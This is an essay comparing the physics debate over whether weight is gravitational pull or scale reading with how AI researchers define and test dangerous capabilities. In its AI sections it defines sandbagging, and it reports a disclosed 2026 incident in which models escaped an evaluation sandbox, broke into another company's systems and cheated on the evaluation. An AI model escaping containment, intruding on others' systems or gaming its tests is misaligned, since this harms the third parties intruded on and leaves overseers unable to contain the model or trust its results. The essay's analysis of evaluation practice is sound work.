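# Operational and Nominal Definitions of Dangerous AI Capabilities: A Comparison with the Physics Dispute over Weight

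## Scales, tests and two kinds of definition

Physicists define weight in two main ways, as the pull of gravity or as what a scale reads, and the two give different results for an astronaut in orbit. According to NASA's *What is Microgravity?*, the Earth's gravitational field about 250 miles up has 88.8 percent of its strength at the surface, so by the first definition the astronaut has lost about a ninth of their weight. A scale under the astronaut's feet reads zero, so by the second definition the astronaut is weightless.

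A scale on the International Space Station reads zero under an astronaut because the station is in free fall, meaning that only gravity accelerates it. The scale falls together with the astronaut, so the astronaut never presses on it. The station's height does not explain the reading. NASA's *What Is Microgravity?* (Grades 5-8) describes an imaginary ladder that reaches the station. Someone who weighs 100 pounds on the ground would still weigh 90 pounds at the top.

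Physicists agree about all of this. For a 70-kilogram astronaut, both camps calculate a pull of roughly 610 newtons from the Earth and a push of zero from the scale. They disagree only about which force to call "weight", and physics teachers have argued about that since the 1960s. Even NASA's teaching material uses the word inconsistently. On the page for schools, astronauts in orbit move "equipment weighing hundreds of pounds" with their fingertips. On the other page, an object in orbit would register "0" on a scale, and weight varies between the Earth, the moon and orbit.

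A similar question comes up when people test AI systems for dangerous abilities. Suppose a team asks a system to rent a server, install a copy of itself there and keep the copy running, all without human help, and the system fails. Does it lack the ability to act autonomously? Perhaps the team wrote a clumsy prompt, allowed too little time or left out a tool the system needed. The system may then still have the ability, just as the Earth still pulls on the astronaut, and the test has only produced a low reading. Or perhaps being able to act autonomously means nothing more than succeeding at tests like this one.

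The comparison with weight is an inference from outside both fields. The physics teachers who argue about weight are not thinking about AI, and the AI researchers who worry about their tests do not appeal to scales. The comparison may turn out to be poor, and judging it requires the vocabulary of both fields.

### Weight, defined by a theory or by a procedure

Mass is the amount of matter in an object, measured in kilograms. An astronaut whose mass is 70 kilograms on the ground has the same mass on the moon and in orbit. A force is a push or a pull, measured in newtons. The Earth pulls on a 100-gram apple with a force of about one newton. When a person stands on a bathroom scale, the Earth pulls down on them and the scale pushes up. The spring in the scale responds only to the contact force between the scale and the person's feet. On the ground, that force is so close to the pull of gravity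 that shoppers and doctors can ignore the difference.

The names for the two kinds of definition come from physics education. In *Excurse to the History of Weight Concept*, a text for high school teachers, Galili and Tseitlin (2010) call a definition nominal when it introduces a concept on the basis of a theory. The standard example, based on Newton's theory of gravitation, defines the weight of an object as the gravitational force on it.

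An operational definition names a measuring procedure instead. "Weight is the result of weighing" is a first attempt, but Galili and Tseitlin find it too loose because it doesn't specify which instrument to use or how. A balance, for example, compares a body with a standard, so it does not register the small changes in weight between latitudes and is better suited to measuring mass. Galili and Tseitlin therefore specify a standard weighing, in which a calibrated spring scale weighs a body at rest. The demand for such definitions comes from operationalism, the doctrine that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it, but one can give an operational definition without accepting the doctrine. Galili and Tseitlin want both kinds of definition for every physical concept and regard them as complementary.

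A nominal definition of weight need not equate it with gravity, and can give the same result as the scale. Galili and Tseitlin state a second nominal definition, which they call elastic, in which weight is the force that a body exerts on its support while the body is at rest for a given observer. This definition also comes from theory, but it gives the orbiting astronaut a weight of zero, as the scale does. Vjera Lopac, a physicist at the University of Zagreb, reported in an article submitted in 2012 that most physicists accept a definition which Lopac calls theoretical, in which weight is mass times the local acceleration of free fall. That definition depends on the observer's position and motion, and it is also consistent with calling a body in orbit weightless.

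The labels are also used inconsistently. *Advantages of adopting the operational definition of weight*, a 2005 paper, gives the operational definition as the force that a body exerts on its support or suspender. Galili and Tseitlin class nearly the same wording as nominal. Whether a definition comes from a theory or a procedure is therefore a separate question from whether it defines weight by gravity or by the scale. In the weight dispute, "nominal" refers only to a definition's origin, so a nominal definition need not be the gravitational one, although that is the most familiar example.

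Philosophers use "nominal" in another sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains that a nominal definition gives the meaning of a word, while a real definition gives the nature of the thing. John Locke's example of gold roughly illustrates the contrast. The nominal essence of gold is the idea that the word stands for, say a yellow body of a certain weight that one can hammer and melt. Its real essence is the constitution of its invisible parts, on which those qualities depend. One finds a nominal definition by studying how people use the word, and a real definition by studying the thing.

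Newton arrived at the gravitational definition by comparing the fall of bodies near the ground with the motion of the moon, not by asking how people talk about heaviness. He concluded that the same force acted on both. His definition looks much more like a real definition than a nominal one, in the philosophers' sense of those words.

The etymology may be part of the trouble. Galili and Tseitlin explain "nominal" by the Greek *nomos*, law, which would suit a definition that rests on a law of physics. But the usual derivation is from Latin. The online Latin dictionary at Perseus traces *nōmĭnālis* to *nomen*, name, and glosses it as "of or belonging to a name". Etymonline derives the English word from the same root and dates the sense that opposes names to things to the 1610s. The Greek word for law survives in "autonomy", but not in "nominal". The philosophers' usage therefore fits the word's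 origin better. The physics teachers' usage is harmless as long as one remembers that "nominal" there means "taken from a theory".

### What an AI evaluation measures

In AI research, a model is the trained program, and a system is the model plus the parts around it, such as a chat window, a content filter or a tool for running code. The distinction matters for testing because the same model can do more in one system than in another.

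A benchmark is a standardised test. The research agenda *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) gives the example of a set of software tasks that take human professionals seconds, minutes or hours. An evaluation is the whole procedure that produces a result about an AI system, including the tasks, tools, prompts, budget and scoring. Two teams can run the same benchmark but carry out different evaluations if one gives the system an hour and a web browser and the other gives it ten minutes and no browser.

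Casper and colleagues warn that results may depend substantially on such choices. They ask evaluators to record the system version, the environment, the task, how testers elicited the system's performance, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour with a risk. Much of this resembles Galili and Tseitlin's requirement to name the apparatus and procedure used in weighing. The request for assumptions goes further, because evaluators use behaviour in the test as evidence about something outside it.

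A capability is what an AI system can do, such as find a security flaw in a program. The dispute is over whether a capability is anything more than test performance, and common usage leans towards saying that it is. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define "sandbagging" as a system performing below its capabilities on evaluations. If a capability were just the score on a given evaluation, no system could sandbag on that evaluation, because its score could not fall below its capability. A defender of the operational view could reply, without referring to hidden abilities, that a sandbagging system scores lower on this evaluation than on another one with different prompts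 or further training. This reply works only if somebody can specify the other evaluation.

A propensity is what a system tends to do when a situation gives it a reason to. A system may be able to write a convincing falsehood but seldom do so. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, covers both capabilities and propensities. It lists accuracy on the Virology Capabilities Test under capabilities. Human experts score 22 percent on that test, and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, scores 40.7 percent. The report covers lapses of honesty under propensities, meaning outputs that contradict what the model has learned and retained.

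Researchers cannot measure capabilities and propensities in quite the same way. In a standard capability model, each task has a difficulty, and a system whose ability exceeds that difficulty will probably succeed. More ability never lowers the chance of success. Too much or too little of a propensity such as risk aversion can lower it, because a timid system will fail some tasks and a reckless one will fail others. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore gives each task a lower and an upper bound on the propensity, and estimates the system's propensity from its answers across many tasks.

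In experiments on risk aversion and three other traits, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that systems with similar capabilities differed predictably in task performance because they differed in propensities. So a system that fails a test of autonomous action, like the one that failed to copy itself to a server, might be cautious rather than incapable. The experiments did not test dangerous capabilities, but they show that a low score does not establish that a capability is missing, and that the effect of propensities on scores can sometimes be measured.

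### When a capability is dangerous

Existing tests for dangerous capabilities cover hazardous knowledge, cyberattacks and self-proliferation, which is roughly the task with the rented server. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno (2026) defines a capability as dangerous if it substantially loosens a constraint, such as a shortage of expertise, money or time, that now keeps someone from doing harm by a realistic route. *FUSE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing language models, likewise holds that the term requires a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and by what route.

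In this usage, the danger depends on both the system and its user. Musheno pictures a ladder leading to a harmful outcome. A government laboratory starts with most of the rungs in place, a novice starts with very few, and the AI system adds some. The same added rungs can be enough for the laboratory to reach the top while leaving the novice far below it.

Studies in biology show how much the choice of test matters. In one study that Musheno describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which used models from mid-2025, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. The models are old by now, but anyone who says a model "helps novices with virology" still has to say whether it helps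 on paper or at the bench.

Musheno also distinguishes danger from misalignment, the failure of a system to behave as its developers and users intend, because an obedient system can help a criminal and a disobedient one can be harmless. In July 2026 the two occurred together. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The escape and break-in were better evidence of the models' ability to attack computers than their score on the set tasks would have been.

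Such judgements have consequences because of capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a company policy or a law requires extra safeguards. For instance, a developer might promise tighter security once a model can substantially help with cyberattacks. Casper and colleagues note that people who set risk thresholds often define them by measurable indicators such as evaluation results, and that risk assessments determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars.

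### The question about tests

AI researchers sometimes call their own definitions "operational". *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, calls its definition of cyber capability operational "because it can be evaluated through tasks and benchmarks". This standard is much weaker than that of Galili and Tseitlin, who want the definition to name the measuring procedure. The review requires only that some procedure be available. By the weaker standard, the gravitational definition of weight is also operational, since anyone can measure a body's mass and the local strength of gravity and multiply the two. So an AI paper that uses the word "operational" does not necessarily equate a capability with a score.

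That leaves three questions. What is the weight dispute about, given that the two camps agree on the forces? Do AI evaluators define autonomy, deception and other dangerous capabilities by their tests, or do they treat the scores as evidence of something else? And if some evaluators define a capability by its test, what follows for a developer whose system scores just below a threshold? A physics teacher who picks the wrong definition of weight will confuse some students, but both definitions lead people to expect the astronaut to float. It is less obvious that both kinds of definition lead people to expect the same behaviour from an AI system after the test.

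## Weight as the pull of gravity and weight as the scale reading

The gravitational definition of weight fits on one line:

W = mg

Here m is the mass of the body and g is the acceleration that gravity gives a falling body, about 9.8 metres per second per second (m/s²) near the ground. A person with a mass of 70 kilograms therefore weighs 70 × 9.8 = 686 newtons. The formula has no term for a scale or a floor, so a person weighs the same just after stepping off a diving board as when standing on it.

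The formula became official in 1901. People were using "weight" sometimes for mass and sometimes for force, and the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), which oversees the metric system, wanted to end the confusion. It declared that the kilogram is the unit of mass and that weight is a force, equal to the body's mass times "the acceleration due to gravity" (CGPM, 1901). The proceedings include the draft that the astronomer Wilhelm Foerster read to the meeting, which also distinguished mass, as a quantity of matter, from weight, as a kind of force. The declaration was meant to separate weight from mass, and it does not cover the reading of a scale in a moving lift.

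The conference also adopted a conventional value for the acceleration, 9.80665 m/s², and defined a body's "standard weight" as its mass multiplied by that value. The standard weight of a 70-kilogram person is 686.5 newtons in Paris, on the moon and in orbit, because neither factor changes and standard weight is in effect mass expressed in other units.

Chemists have a similar definition. The entry *weight, G* in the dictionary of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) defines weight as the force of gravity on a body, equal to its mass times the acceleration of free fall. The two parts of this definition differ slightly because a body's measured acceleration in free fall depends on the Earth's rotation as well as on gravity.

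### What the scale reads

Under the operational definition, weight is the result of standard weighing. Newton's laws predict the result, and *Advantages of adopting the operational definition of weight* works through the case of a person on a bathroom scale in a lift. Gravity pulls the person down with a force mg, and the platform of the scale pushes up with a force N. By Newton's second law, the difference between them equals the person's mass times their downward acceleration, a:

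mg − N = ma, and therefore N = m(g − a)

By Newton's third law, the person pushes down on the platform as hard as it pushes up on them. That push compresses the spring, so the scale reads N.

For a 70-kilogram person in a lift at rest, a is zero and the scale reads 686 newtons. If the lift accelerates upward at 2 m/s², a is −2 and the reading rises to 70 × 11.8 = 826 newtons. If it accelerates downward at 2 m/s², the reading drops to 70 × 7.8 = 546 newtons. If the cable breaks, a equals g and the scale reads zero.

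The lift's speed does not affect the scale reading. In a lift climbing at constant speed, the scale reads 686 newtons, as it does on the ground. A lift that slows down as it rises is accelerating downward, so the reading falls.

The formula can also give a negative number. If a motor accelerates the lift downward at 12 m/s², faster than free fall, N is −154 newtons. An ordinary scale cannot pull, so the floor drops away from the passenger and the ceiling catches up with them. A scale fixed to the ceiling would then read 154 newtons. *Advantages* takes "down" to be the direction of the weight force, so for this passenger "down" is toward the ceiling.

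Standard weighing requires a body at rest relative to the scale. Bobbing up and down on a bathroom scale moves the needle, although the Earth's pull on the person hardly changes. This isn't a standard weighing, because the person is moving relative to the scale. A person standing still in an accelerating lift does meet the requirement, so by the operational definition the 826 newtons are their weight. People who use the gravitational definition call the 686 newtons the true weight and the 826 newtons the apparent weight.

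The orbiting astronaut is in free fall, as in the case of the broken cable. Newton's law of gravitation gives the acceleration due to gravity as GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass and r is the distance from the Earth's centre. At a height of 400 kilometres, r is about 6,771 kilometres and the acceleration is about 8.69 m/s², so the Earth still pulls on a 70-kilogram astronaut with about 608 newtons. (*Advantages* gives the acceleration there as around 8.4 m/s², which must be a slip, because the same paper puts the loss of gravity at only 12 percent.) The space station and the astronaut both accelerate towards the Earth at 8.69 m/s², so N = 70 × (8.69 − 8.69) = 0. They don't hit the ground because they are also moving sideways at about 7.7 kilometres per second, and the Earth's surface curves away beneath them as fast as they fall.

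In practice the reading is not exactly zero. Thin air slows the station slightly, and gravity weakens by about one part in a million for every three metres of height, so different parts of the station would fall at slightly different rates if nothing held them together. According to *Advantages*, it is difficult to get the leftover acceleration in a crewed spacecraft below a ten-thousandth of g. For the astronaut that amounts to 0.07 newtons, about the weight of a one-euro coin on the ground. Engineers call these conditions "microgravity", which misleadingly suggests that the Earth's pull has nearly vanished. The astronaut would have to travel about 17 times as far away as the moon for the pull to shrink to a millionth of its surface value.

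### Equator, pole and balance

The Earth's rotation lowers a scale reading in the same way as a lift accelerating downwards. It carries a person at the equator around a circle once a day, and anything that moves in a circle accelerates towards the centre. At the equator this acceleration is about 0.034 m/s², so by the same formula, N = m(g − a), the scale reads about 2.4 newtons less than the Earth's pull on a 70-kilogram person. The rotation doesn't lower the reading at the poles, because a person there isn't carried around a circle.

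The measured difference between the two places is somewhat larger. A freely falling body accelerates at 9.780 m/s² at the equator and 9.832 m/s² at the North Pole, so a scale that reads 688.3 newtons at the pole reads 684.6 at the equator. About two thirds of the difference comes from the Earth's rotation, and most of the rest comes from its bulge, which puts a person at the equator farther from the centre and so weakens the pull of gravity. Both definitions therefore make the person lighter at the equator, but by different amounts.

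The rotation also tilts the vertical, so at temperate latitudes a plumb line hangs about a tenth of a degree away from the direction of the Earth's pull. *Weight, Gravitational Force, Gravity, g, Latitude, et cetera* (2002), by jsd, illustrates this with a story about builders who set the rim of a 50-foot-wide swimming pool at right angles to that pull instead of to a plumb line. One side of the rim was just over an inch too high above the water.

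A two-pan balance does not register changes in local acceleration, because they affect both pans equally and cancel out. A kilogram of gold balances a one-kilogram standard at the pole, at the equator, on the moon and in an accelerating lift. A spring scale calibrated in kilograms at the pole would show only 995 grams for the same gold at the equator, so sellers have to calibrate spring scales where they use them. In free fall the balance is useless, because neither load presses on its pan and any two loads seem to match.

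### The standard definition and the choice of frame

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines the quantities used in mechanics in *Quantities and units*. The current edition (2019) defines weight as the force on a body in the Earth's gravitational field, equal to the body's mass times the local acceleration of free fall. This definition includes the effect of the Earth's rotation, which lowers the scale reading of a 70-kilogram person at the equator by 2.4 newtons. To someone turning with the Earth, this effect looks like a small outward push, called the centrifugal force. ISO's weight combines this push with the pull of gravity, so the person weighs 684.6 newtons, which matches the scale reading. ISO also calls weight "an example of a gravitational force", which is hard to reconcile with including a centrifugal one.

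The 2006 edition explicitly tied the effect of rotation to a choice of reference frame (the standpoint from which someone measures positions and motions) and excluded the buoyancy of the air. The 2019 edition omits both remarks, although according to its foreword, some definitions are now stated "physically more precisely". Both remarks still appear in Electropedia's *weight* (2011), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission. ISO's *Amendment 1* (2025) updates the references and the sentence that introduces the list, and ISO is developing a new edition.

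Air pushes up on everything in it, just as water does. A 70-kilogram person displaces about 84 grams of air, so if weight is defined to exclude buoyancy, an ordinary scale on the ground reads about 0.8 newtons too low. That is about a third of the effect of the Earth's rotation at the equator. The Electropedia entry counts the effect of rotation as part of the weight but leaves out buoyancy, although both change the scale reading only slightly.

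The choice of frame matters much more. When a 70 kg passenger drops a coin in a lift that is accelerating upward at 2 m/s², the coin accelerates downward at 9.8 m/s² relative to the ground and 11.8 m/s² relative to the cabin. If weight is mass times the acceleration of free fall, the passenger weighs 686 newtons in the ground frame and 826 newtons in the cabin frame. The 2019 wording mentions only the Earth and does not specify which frame to use in a lift.

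jsd makes the frame part of the definition, so that a pencil in an orbiting spaceship is weightless in the ship's frame and has weight in a frame fixed to the ground. On this view it makes no sense to call one of the weights true and the other apparent. Nor does weight always match the scale reading. Imagine a lift in free fall at the North Pole, and extend its frame around the whole Earth. In that frame a bear standing on the polar ice is weightless, and a penguin at the South Pole has twice its usual weight. Scales under the two animals would show nothing unusual. Mass times free-fall acceleration agrees with the scale only if the frame moves with the body, and only if nothing else, such as water, helps to hold the body up.

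### From Euclid's balance to Einstein's lift

People weighed things for thousands of years before anyone had a theory of weight. Galili and Tseitlin credit Euclid with the first operational definition of weight, as a measure of how heavy or light one thing is compared with another on a balance. Euclid's procedure measures what physicists now call mass.

In Aristotle's theory, weight was the tendency of a body to return to its natural place, which shows itself when the body falls or presses on a support. The heavenly bodies seemed to do neither, so he concluded that they were weightless. Medieval scholars later noticed that falling bodies speed up, which in Aristotle's physics meant that they gained weight. They therefore attributed to a falling body a second, "accidental" weight that grew as it fell, whereas under the modern operational definition the body has no weight until it lands.

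Newton identified weight with the force of gravity and showed that this force depends only on a body's mass, not its material. He hung two equal wooden boxes from threads 11 feet long, filled one with wood, and put an equal weight of gold in the other. If gravity pulled harder on a kilogram of gold than on a kilogram of wood, the gold would have swung faster, but the boxes swung in time with each other through many swings. He got the same result with silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, water and wheat.

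Newton also gave a way to measure weight, by the opposing force just sufficient to stop a body from descending. Galili and Tseitlin trace the later trouble to this method, because weighing gives different results at different latitudes and does not reliably indicate the gravitational force. The terms "true" and "apparent" weight distinguished the gravitational force from the result of weighing. A body seems lighter in water, for example, but Newton held that only its apparent weight changes. In 1765, Leonhard Euler likewise distinguished a body's weight from the pressure that weight causes it to exert on its support.

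An alternative was available even before Newton published. In 1659 Christiaan Huygens imagined a man who rides on the edge of a huge spinning wheel and holds a lead ball on a string. The man feels the ball pull outward. Huygens worked out that if the man lets go, the ball's distance from him at first grows with the square of the time, as a falling stone's does in Galileo's law. To the man, the outward pull behaves just as gravity does. Galili and Tseitlin think that Huygens could have separated weight from gravity, but he lacked Newton's laws and did not do so.

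Albert Einstein set the corresponding thought experiment in a lift, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach retold it in 1927. A physicist in a closed box sees a spring with a mass hanging from it suddenly stretch. A rope may be pulling the box upward faster and faster, or the planet below may somehow have gained mass and be pulling harder. Either would stretch the spring by the same amount, and the physicist cannot determine which has happened by any experiment inside the box. If a scale in the box reads 826 newtons for a 70-kilogram person, the box may be accelerating upward at 2 m/s² above the Earth, standing still on a planet where g is 11.8 m/s², or accelerating at 11.8 m/s² in empty space.

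This is the equivalence principle. Inertial mass measures how strongly a body resists acceleration, and gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. The principle depends on the two being in the same proportion for all bodies, which Newton tested with his pendulums. Otherwise, gold and wood would fall at different rates in real gravity but together in an accelerating box, and the physicist could tell the cases apart by dropping one of each. The principle holds strictly only in a small box, because a planet pulls slightly less at the top of a tall one, and a sensitive instrument could detect the difference.

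In 1928, Reichenbach distinguished inertial mass, gravitational mass and weight as three concepts. Galili and Tseitlin read this as the point when weight was separated from gravitational force, but the sentence they quote separates weight from the two kinds of mass and does not mention gravitational force. The further claim that weight is what the scale reads is largely their own. They argue that physics had to redefine weight because weighing cannot reveal whether gravity is acting. *Weight versus gravitational force* (Galili, 2001) had already urged teachers to adopt the operational definition. Someone who prefers the gravitational definition can accept all of Einstein's physics and reply that a spring scale alone is not enough to measure weight.

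### The definitions case by case

A floating swimmer separates the definitions in a way that the lift does not. When the swimmer floats motionless, the water pushes up on them with a force of 686 newtons, but a scale strapped to the soles of their feet reads zero. The swimmer is not in free fall, since a coin they let go of sinks. Under Galili and Tseitlin's elastic definition, weight is the force on the support. If the water counts as the support, the swimmer weighs 686 newtons rather than zero, because they press on the water with that force.

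A rotating space station works like Huygens's wheel with a floor around the rim. The rim pushes a person inward with a force of mω²r, where ω is the rate of rotation in radians per second and r is the radius. With a radius of 100 metres, three turns a minute would make the scale read 686 newtons. Magnetic boots would not have the same effect because, according to Galili and Tseitlin, real weight compresses the whole body, each layer pressing on the one below, while boots hold only the feet. But a scale between the boots and a steel floor would register the pull of the magnets, so anyone who defines weight by the scale needs a further rule to exclude that reading.

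The table gives the results in newtons for a 70-kilogram person, ignoring the Earth's rotation, the buoyancy of the air and the small leftover accelerations in orbit. The last column uses the reference frame of the person's immediate surroundings, such as the lift cabin, the pool or the station.

| Case | Pull of gravity | Scale at the person's feet | Mass times free-fall acceleration in the local frame |
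|---|---|---|---|
| Standing on the ground | 686 | 686 | 686 |
| Lift accelerating upward at 2 m/s² | 686 | 826 | 826 |
| Lift accelerating downward at 2 m/s² | 686 | 546 | 546 |
| Lift in free fall | 686 | 0 | 0 |
| Orbit at 400 km | 608 | 0 | 0 |
| Floating in water | 686 | 0 | 686 |
| Rim of a rotating station in the same orbit | 608 | 686 | 686 |

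## What physics teachers disagree about, and what classroom studies found

Two free online courses teach the same mechanics but use the word "weight" in incompatible ways. According to the MIT Open Learning Library, a body has no weight if gravity is the only force acting on it, so a person who has just stepped off a diving board is weightless. OpenStax's *Mass and Weight* calls the gravitational definition the most common and useful one in physics and distinguishes free fall from actual weightlessness, so the same person still has weight.

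Textbooks have disagreed for decades about how to define weight. Crease (1963), in *Mass, Weight and 'g'*, blamed them for students' misuse of g, because hardly any two gave the same definition of weight. According to Galili and Tseitlin, some English-language textbooks began to define weight by the spring scale in the 1960s while others kept the gravitational definition, and all Russian textbooks use the scale. Researchers who compared twenty introductory college textbooks found that the books used "weight", "apparent weight" and "weightlessness" inconsistently, sometimes within a single book, and rarely discussed the problem. *The Concept of Weight as Reflecting the Epistemological Changes in Physics* (2025) reports that textbooks are still divided.

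### The case for the scale

Koks (2014), in *What is Weight?*, calls the two sides the Contact Camp and the mg Camp, and belongs to the first. Koks considers neither definition more correct and asks which is more useful, starting from ordinary speech. Physicists sometimes have a good reason to give a common word a new meaning. For example, they say that someone holding a stationary suitcase does no work on it, although the arm gets tired, because that sense of "work" is useful in mechanics. Koks sees no such benefit in redefining "weight", which outside physics already means the heaviness people feel when something holds them up.

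Koks imagines the Earth spinning faster until the ground at the equator moves at orbital speed, about 8 kilometres per second, and a day lasts less than an hour and a half. A person there would float. The Earth would still be pulling on them, so the mg Camp would have to say they were only apparently weightless. Koks thinks "apparent" is a strange word for what is happening to somebody hovering above the ground.

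The force that a scale measures also affects the body in ways that the pull of gravity alone does not. *Advantages of adopting the operational definition of weight* mentions that astronauts' muscles can waste away in orbit, where the Earth pulls on them almost as hard as it does on the ground but nothing presses on their feet. When a bus pulls away at 2 m/s², the force of a standing passenger's feet on the floor tilts backward by about 11 degrees. To keep their balance, the passenger has to lean forward by the same angle, treating the direction of that force as "down".

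Galili and Tseitlin blame the gravitational definition for a famous mistake. In their account of Jules Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865), the travellers become weightless only where the pulls of the Earth and the moon are equal, but they would actually float for the whole of an unpowered flight. Verne was right that the two pulls cancel at that point, but he wrongly assumed that the travellers would feel the pull everywhere else. That assumption is easy to make if the same word is used for the pull and the feeling.

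Another argument comes from relativity. Koks objects that the mg Camp has to call an observer in an accelerating rocket weightless and one on a planet heavy, although by the equivalence principle their experiences can be the same. Galili and Tseitlin add that people inside and outside an accelerating lift agree on a scale reading but explain it differently. These points show that the reading is an important quantity, but not that it has to be called "weight".

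Ordinary speech gives the scale definition only mixed support. Bar (2014), in *The importance of the definition of weight*, favours that definition partly because young children already think of weight as pressure on the hand. But when Bar gave a questionnaire to 186 pupils aged 14, before any lessons on the subject, 65 percent said that an object falling from a table has weight, and 67 percent said the same of an object in a falling lift. By the scale definition, both objects are weightless. Asked what weight means, 49 percent chose "if the object is heavy or light". Bar admits that this answer is ambiguous, since heaviness could be a property of the object, much like mass, or a force on whatever holds it up, and everyday usage seems to include both meanings.

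### The case for gravity

Some of the best arguments for the gravitational definition appeared on an email list for physics teachers. Tarara (1999), in *Re: A weighty subject*, asks where the force called weight comes from. A falling body accelerates, so by Newton's second law some force must be acting on it. Under the gravitational definition, that force is its weight, which comes from the Earth and has the size GMm/r². Someone who defines weight as the scale reading has to say that the falling body's weight is zero, then explain its fall by gravity under another name. Tarara complains that weight in this sense has no physical source and is only "a reaction of the scale to a variety of forces".

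Galili and Tseitlin, who take the other side, ask students what the moon weighs. By the gravitational definition, its weight is the Earth's pull on it, about 2 × 10²⁰ newtons, which keeps it in orbit. By the scale definition, it weighs nothing because it is in free fall. The second answer is consistent but doesn't explain why the moon stays in orbit.

The gravitational definition also gives a body the same weight however it moves. In *Re: Apparent weight*, part of an exchange with fellow physics teacher Roger Pruitt, Eugene Mosca imagines identical twins on two scales. Twin A's scale rests on the floor, and Twin B's rides on a platform that slides down a frictionless slope into a loop-the-loop. If each twin has a mass of 70 kilograms and the platform starts just high enough to get round the loop, Twin B's scale reads about 4,100 newtons at the bottom of the loop and zero at the top, while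 Twin A's stays at 686. Mosca is not ready to teach students a definition under which these readings are the twins' weights.

Pruitt accepts the result, because weight is not an intrinsic property of a body. Gravitational weight isn't intrinsic either, since a body weighs about a sixth as much on the moon as on the Earth. But anyone who knows the body's mass and location can calculate its gravitational weight, whereas predicting the reading of Twin B's scale requires knowing the shape of the track and the speed of the platform.

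Smith (1997), in *Operational Definitions*, asks whether an object has weight when nobody is weighing it. The obvious reply is that its weight is what a scale placed under it would read. This works well for a book on a table, but for a falling stone the definition must also specify how the scale moves. A scale falling with the stone reads zero. A scale on the ground reads zero until the stone lands, and then for an instant reads far more than the stone's weight by anyone's definition. Galili and Tseitlin require the body to be at rest relative to the scale, which selects the falling scale.

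Tarara's last argument is that tens of thousands of textbook problems label the force of gravity "weight", and that it is presumptuous for a few dozen people on an email list to overrule generations of physicists and textbook writers. Mallinckrodt (1999), in a reply under the same title, agrees that introductory physics needs a name for GMm/r², but thinks "the force of gravity" would do. Mallinckrodt considers it a waste to use two good terms for one thing when the scale reading also needs a name, but calls Tarara's choice unfortunate and "not 'wrong'".

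At least one member of the list, Leigh Palmer, changed sides. In 1997, Palmer argued that there was no teaching problem to solve, and that a student who couldn't understand the conventional definition of weight was perhaps not suited to physics. Monce (1997), in *Re: Weight*, replied that students were as bright as ever but lacked study skills and mathematics. By October 1999, Palmer was arguing for a definition based on the scale.

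### Dropping the word

Some physicists would rather not use the word "weight" at all, since both forces already have other names. Laurent Hodges, in *Weightless physics*, describes teaching introductory physics at Iowa State University for many years without it. Hodges's students write mg for "the gravitational force on the object" and call the push of a scale a normal force. In lift problems, Hodges asks for the scale reading. For an astronaut in orbit, mg is the net force, and the class never has to decide whether the astronaut is weightless.

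Gat (1988), in *The Weight of Mass or the Mess of Weight*, also recommends avoiding the word "weight", but for a different reason. Gat worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and worried about engineers who confuse mass with force, because "weight" can mean either and some units of mass and force share a name. For those who must use the word, Gat recommends restricting it to the force of gravity. *Advantages* also favors dropping the word, but because people are unlikely to do so soon, it recommends the scale definition as the next best option, rather than Gat's gravitational one.

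Tarara objects that students who never hear the word in one course will meet it in the next. They will also hear it from astronauts. Scott Orshan (2010) wrote in a later discussion on the same list that "we've lost control of the word". Hodges's method makes the physics easier to teach, but students can still read that astronauts are weightless and conclude that there is no gravity in space.

### Which force, and what kind of definition

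Most of these arguments are about which force should be called weight. A few are about whether a definition should come from a theory or from a measuring procedure, and people easily confuse the two questions. Orshan, for example, welcomed the physicist Al Bartlett's definition of weight as mass times free-fall acceleration in a specified frame, and hoped that astronauts would now stop calling themselves weightless. Mallinckrodt (2010) pointed out that by this definition they *should* call themselves weightless. Orshan had apparently mistaken Bartlett's formula for the gravitational definition.

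In 2001, Galili proposed that teachers distinguish weight from the gravitational force and that they replace the gravitational definition of weight with the operational one. A teacher can make the first change and still define weight by a theory, as Galili and Tseitlin do with their elastic definition.

Gravitational weight can also be defined operationally. Galili and Tseitlin set this as an exercise for students, under the name "true weight", but give no answer. One possible answer uses an ordinary spring scale. *Advantages* notes that a spring scale can measure the force of gravity if the scale and the body are both at rest relative to the Earth, and at the North Pole the Earth's rotation does not affect the reading. The gravitational weight of an astronaut 400 kilometres up could therefore be defined as the reading on a scale at the top of a tower of that height at the pole. A 70-kilogram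 person standing on the scale would get a reading of 608 newtons, which is the force with which the Earth pulls on an astronaut of the same mass.

Nobody can build such a tower, but the measurement has a practical version. The astronaut sits in a chair attached to a spring and bounces. With a spring that exerts 700 newtons for every metre of stretch, a 70-kilogram person takes about two seconds per bounce, and that time gives their mass without using gravity. People on the ground measure the station's speed, v, and its distance from the centre of the Earth, r. Its acceleration is v²/r, or about 8.69 m/s². Multiplying the mass by the acceleration again gives 608 newtons.

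This procedure relies on theory. It assumes that gravity alone keeps the station in orbit, and it treats the Earth's centre as unaccelerated. Standard weighing relies on theory too, though, since calibrating a spring requires a law that connects its stretch with the force on it. Each force therefore has both kinds of definition:

| | Defined by a theory | Defined by a procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pull of gravity | The gravitational force on the body, GMm/r² | The reading of a scale at rest on a polar tower, or measured mass times measured orbital acceleration |
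| Force on the support | The force that a body exerts on its support while at rest for a given observer | The result of standard weighing |

Two of the procedures use a spring scale, which stays still above the Earth in the top row and moves with the body in the bottom row.

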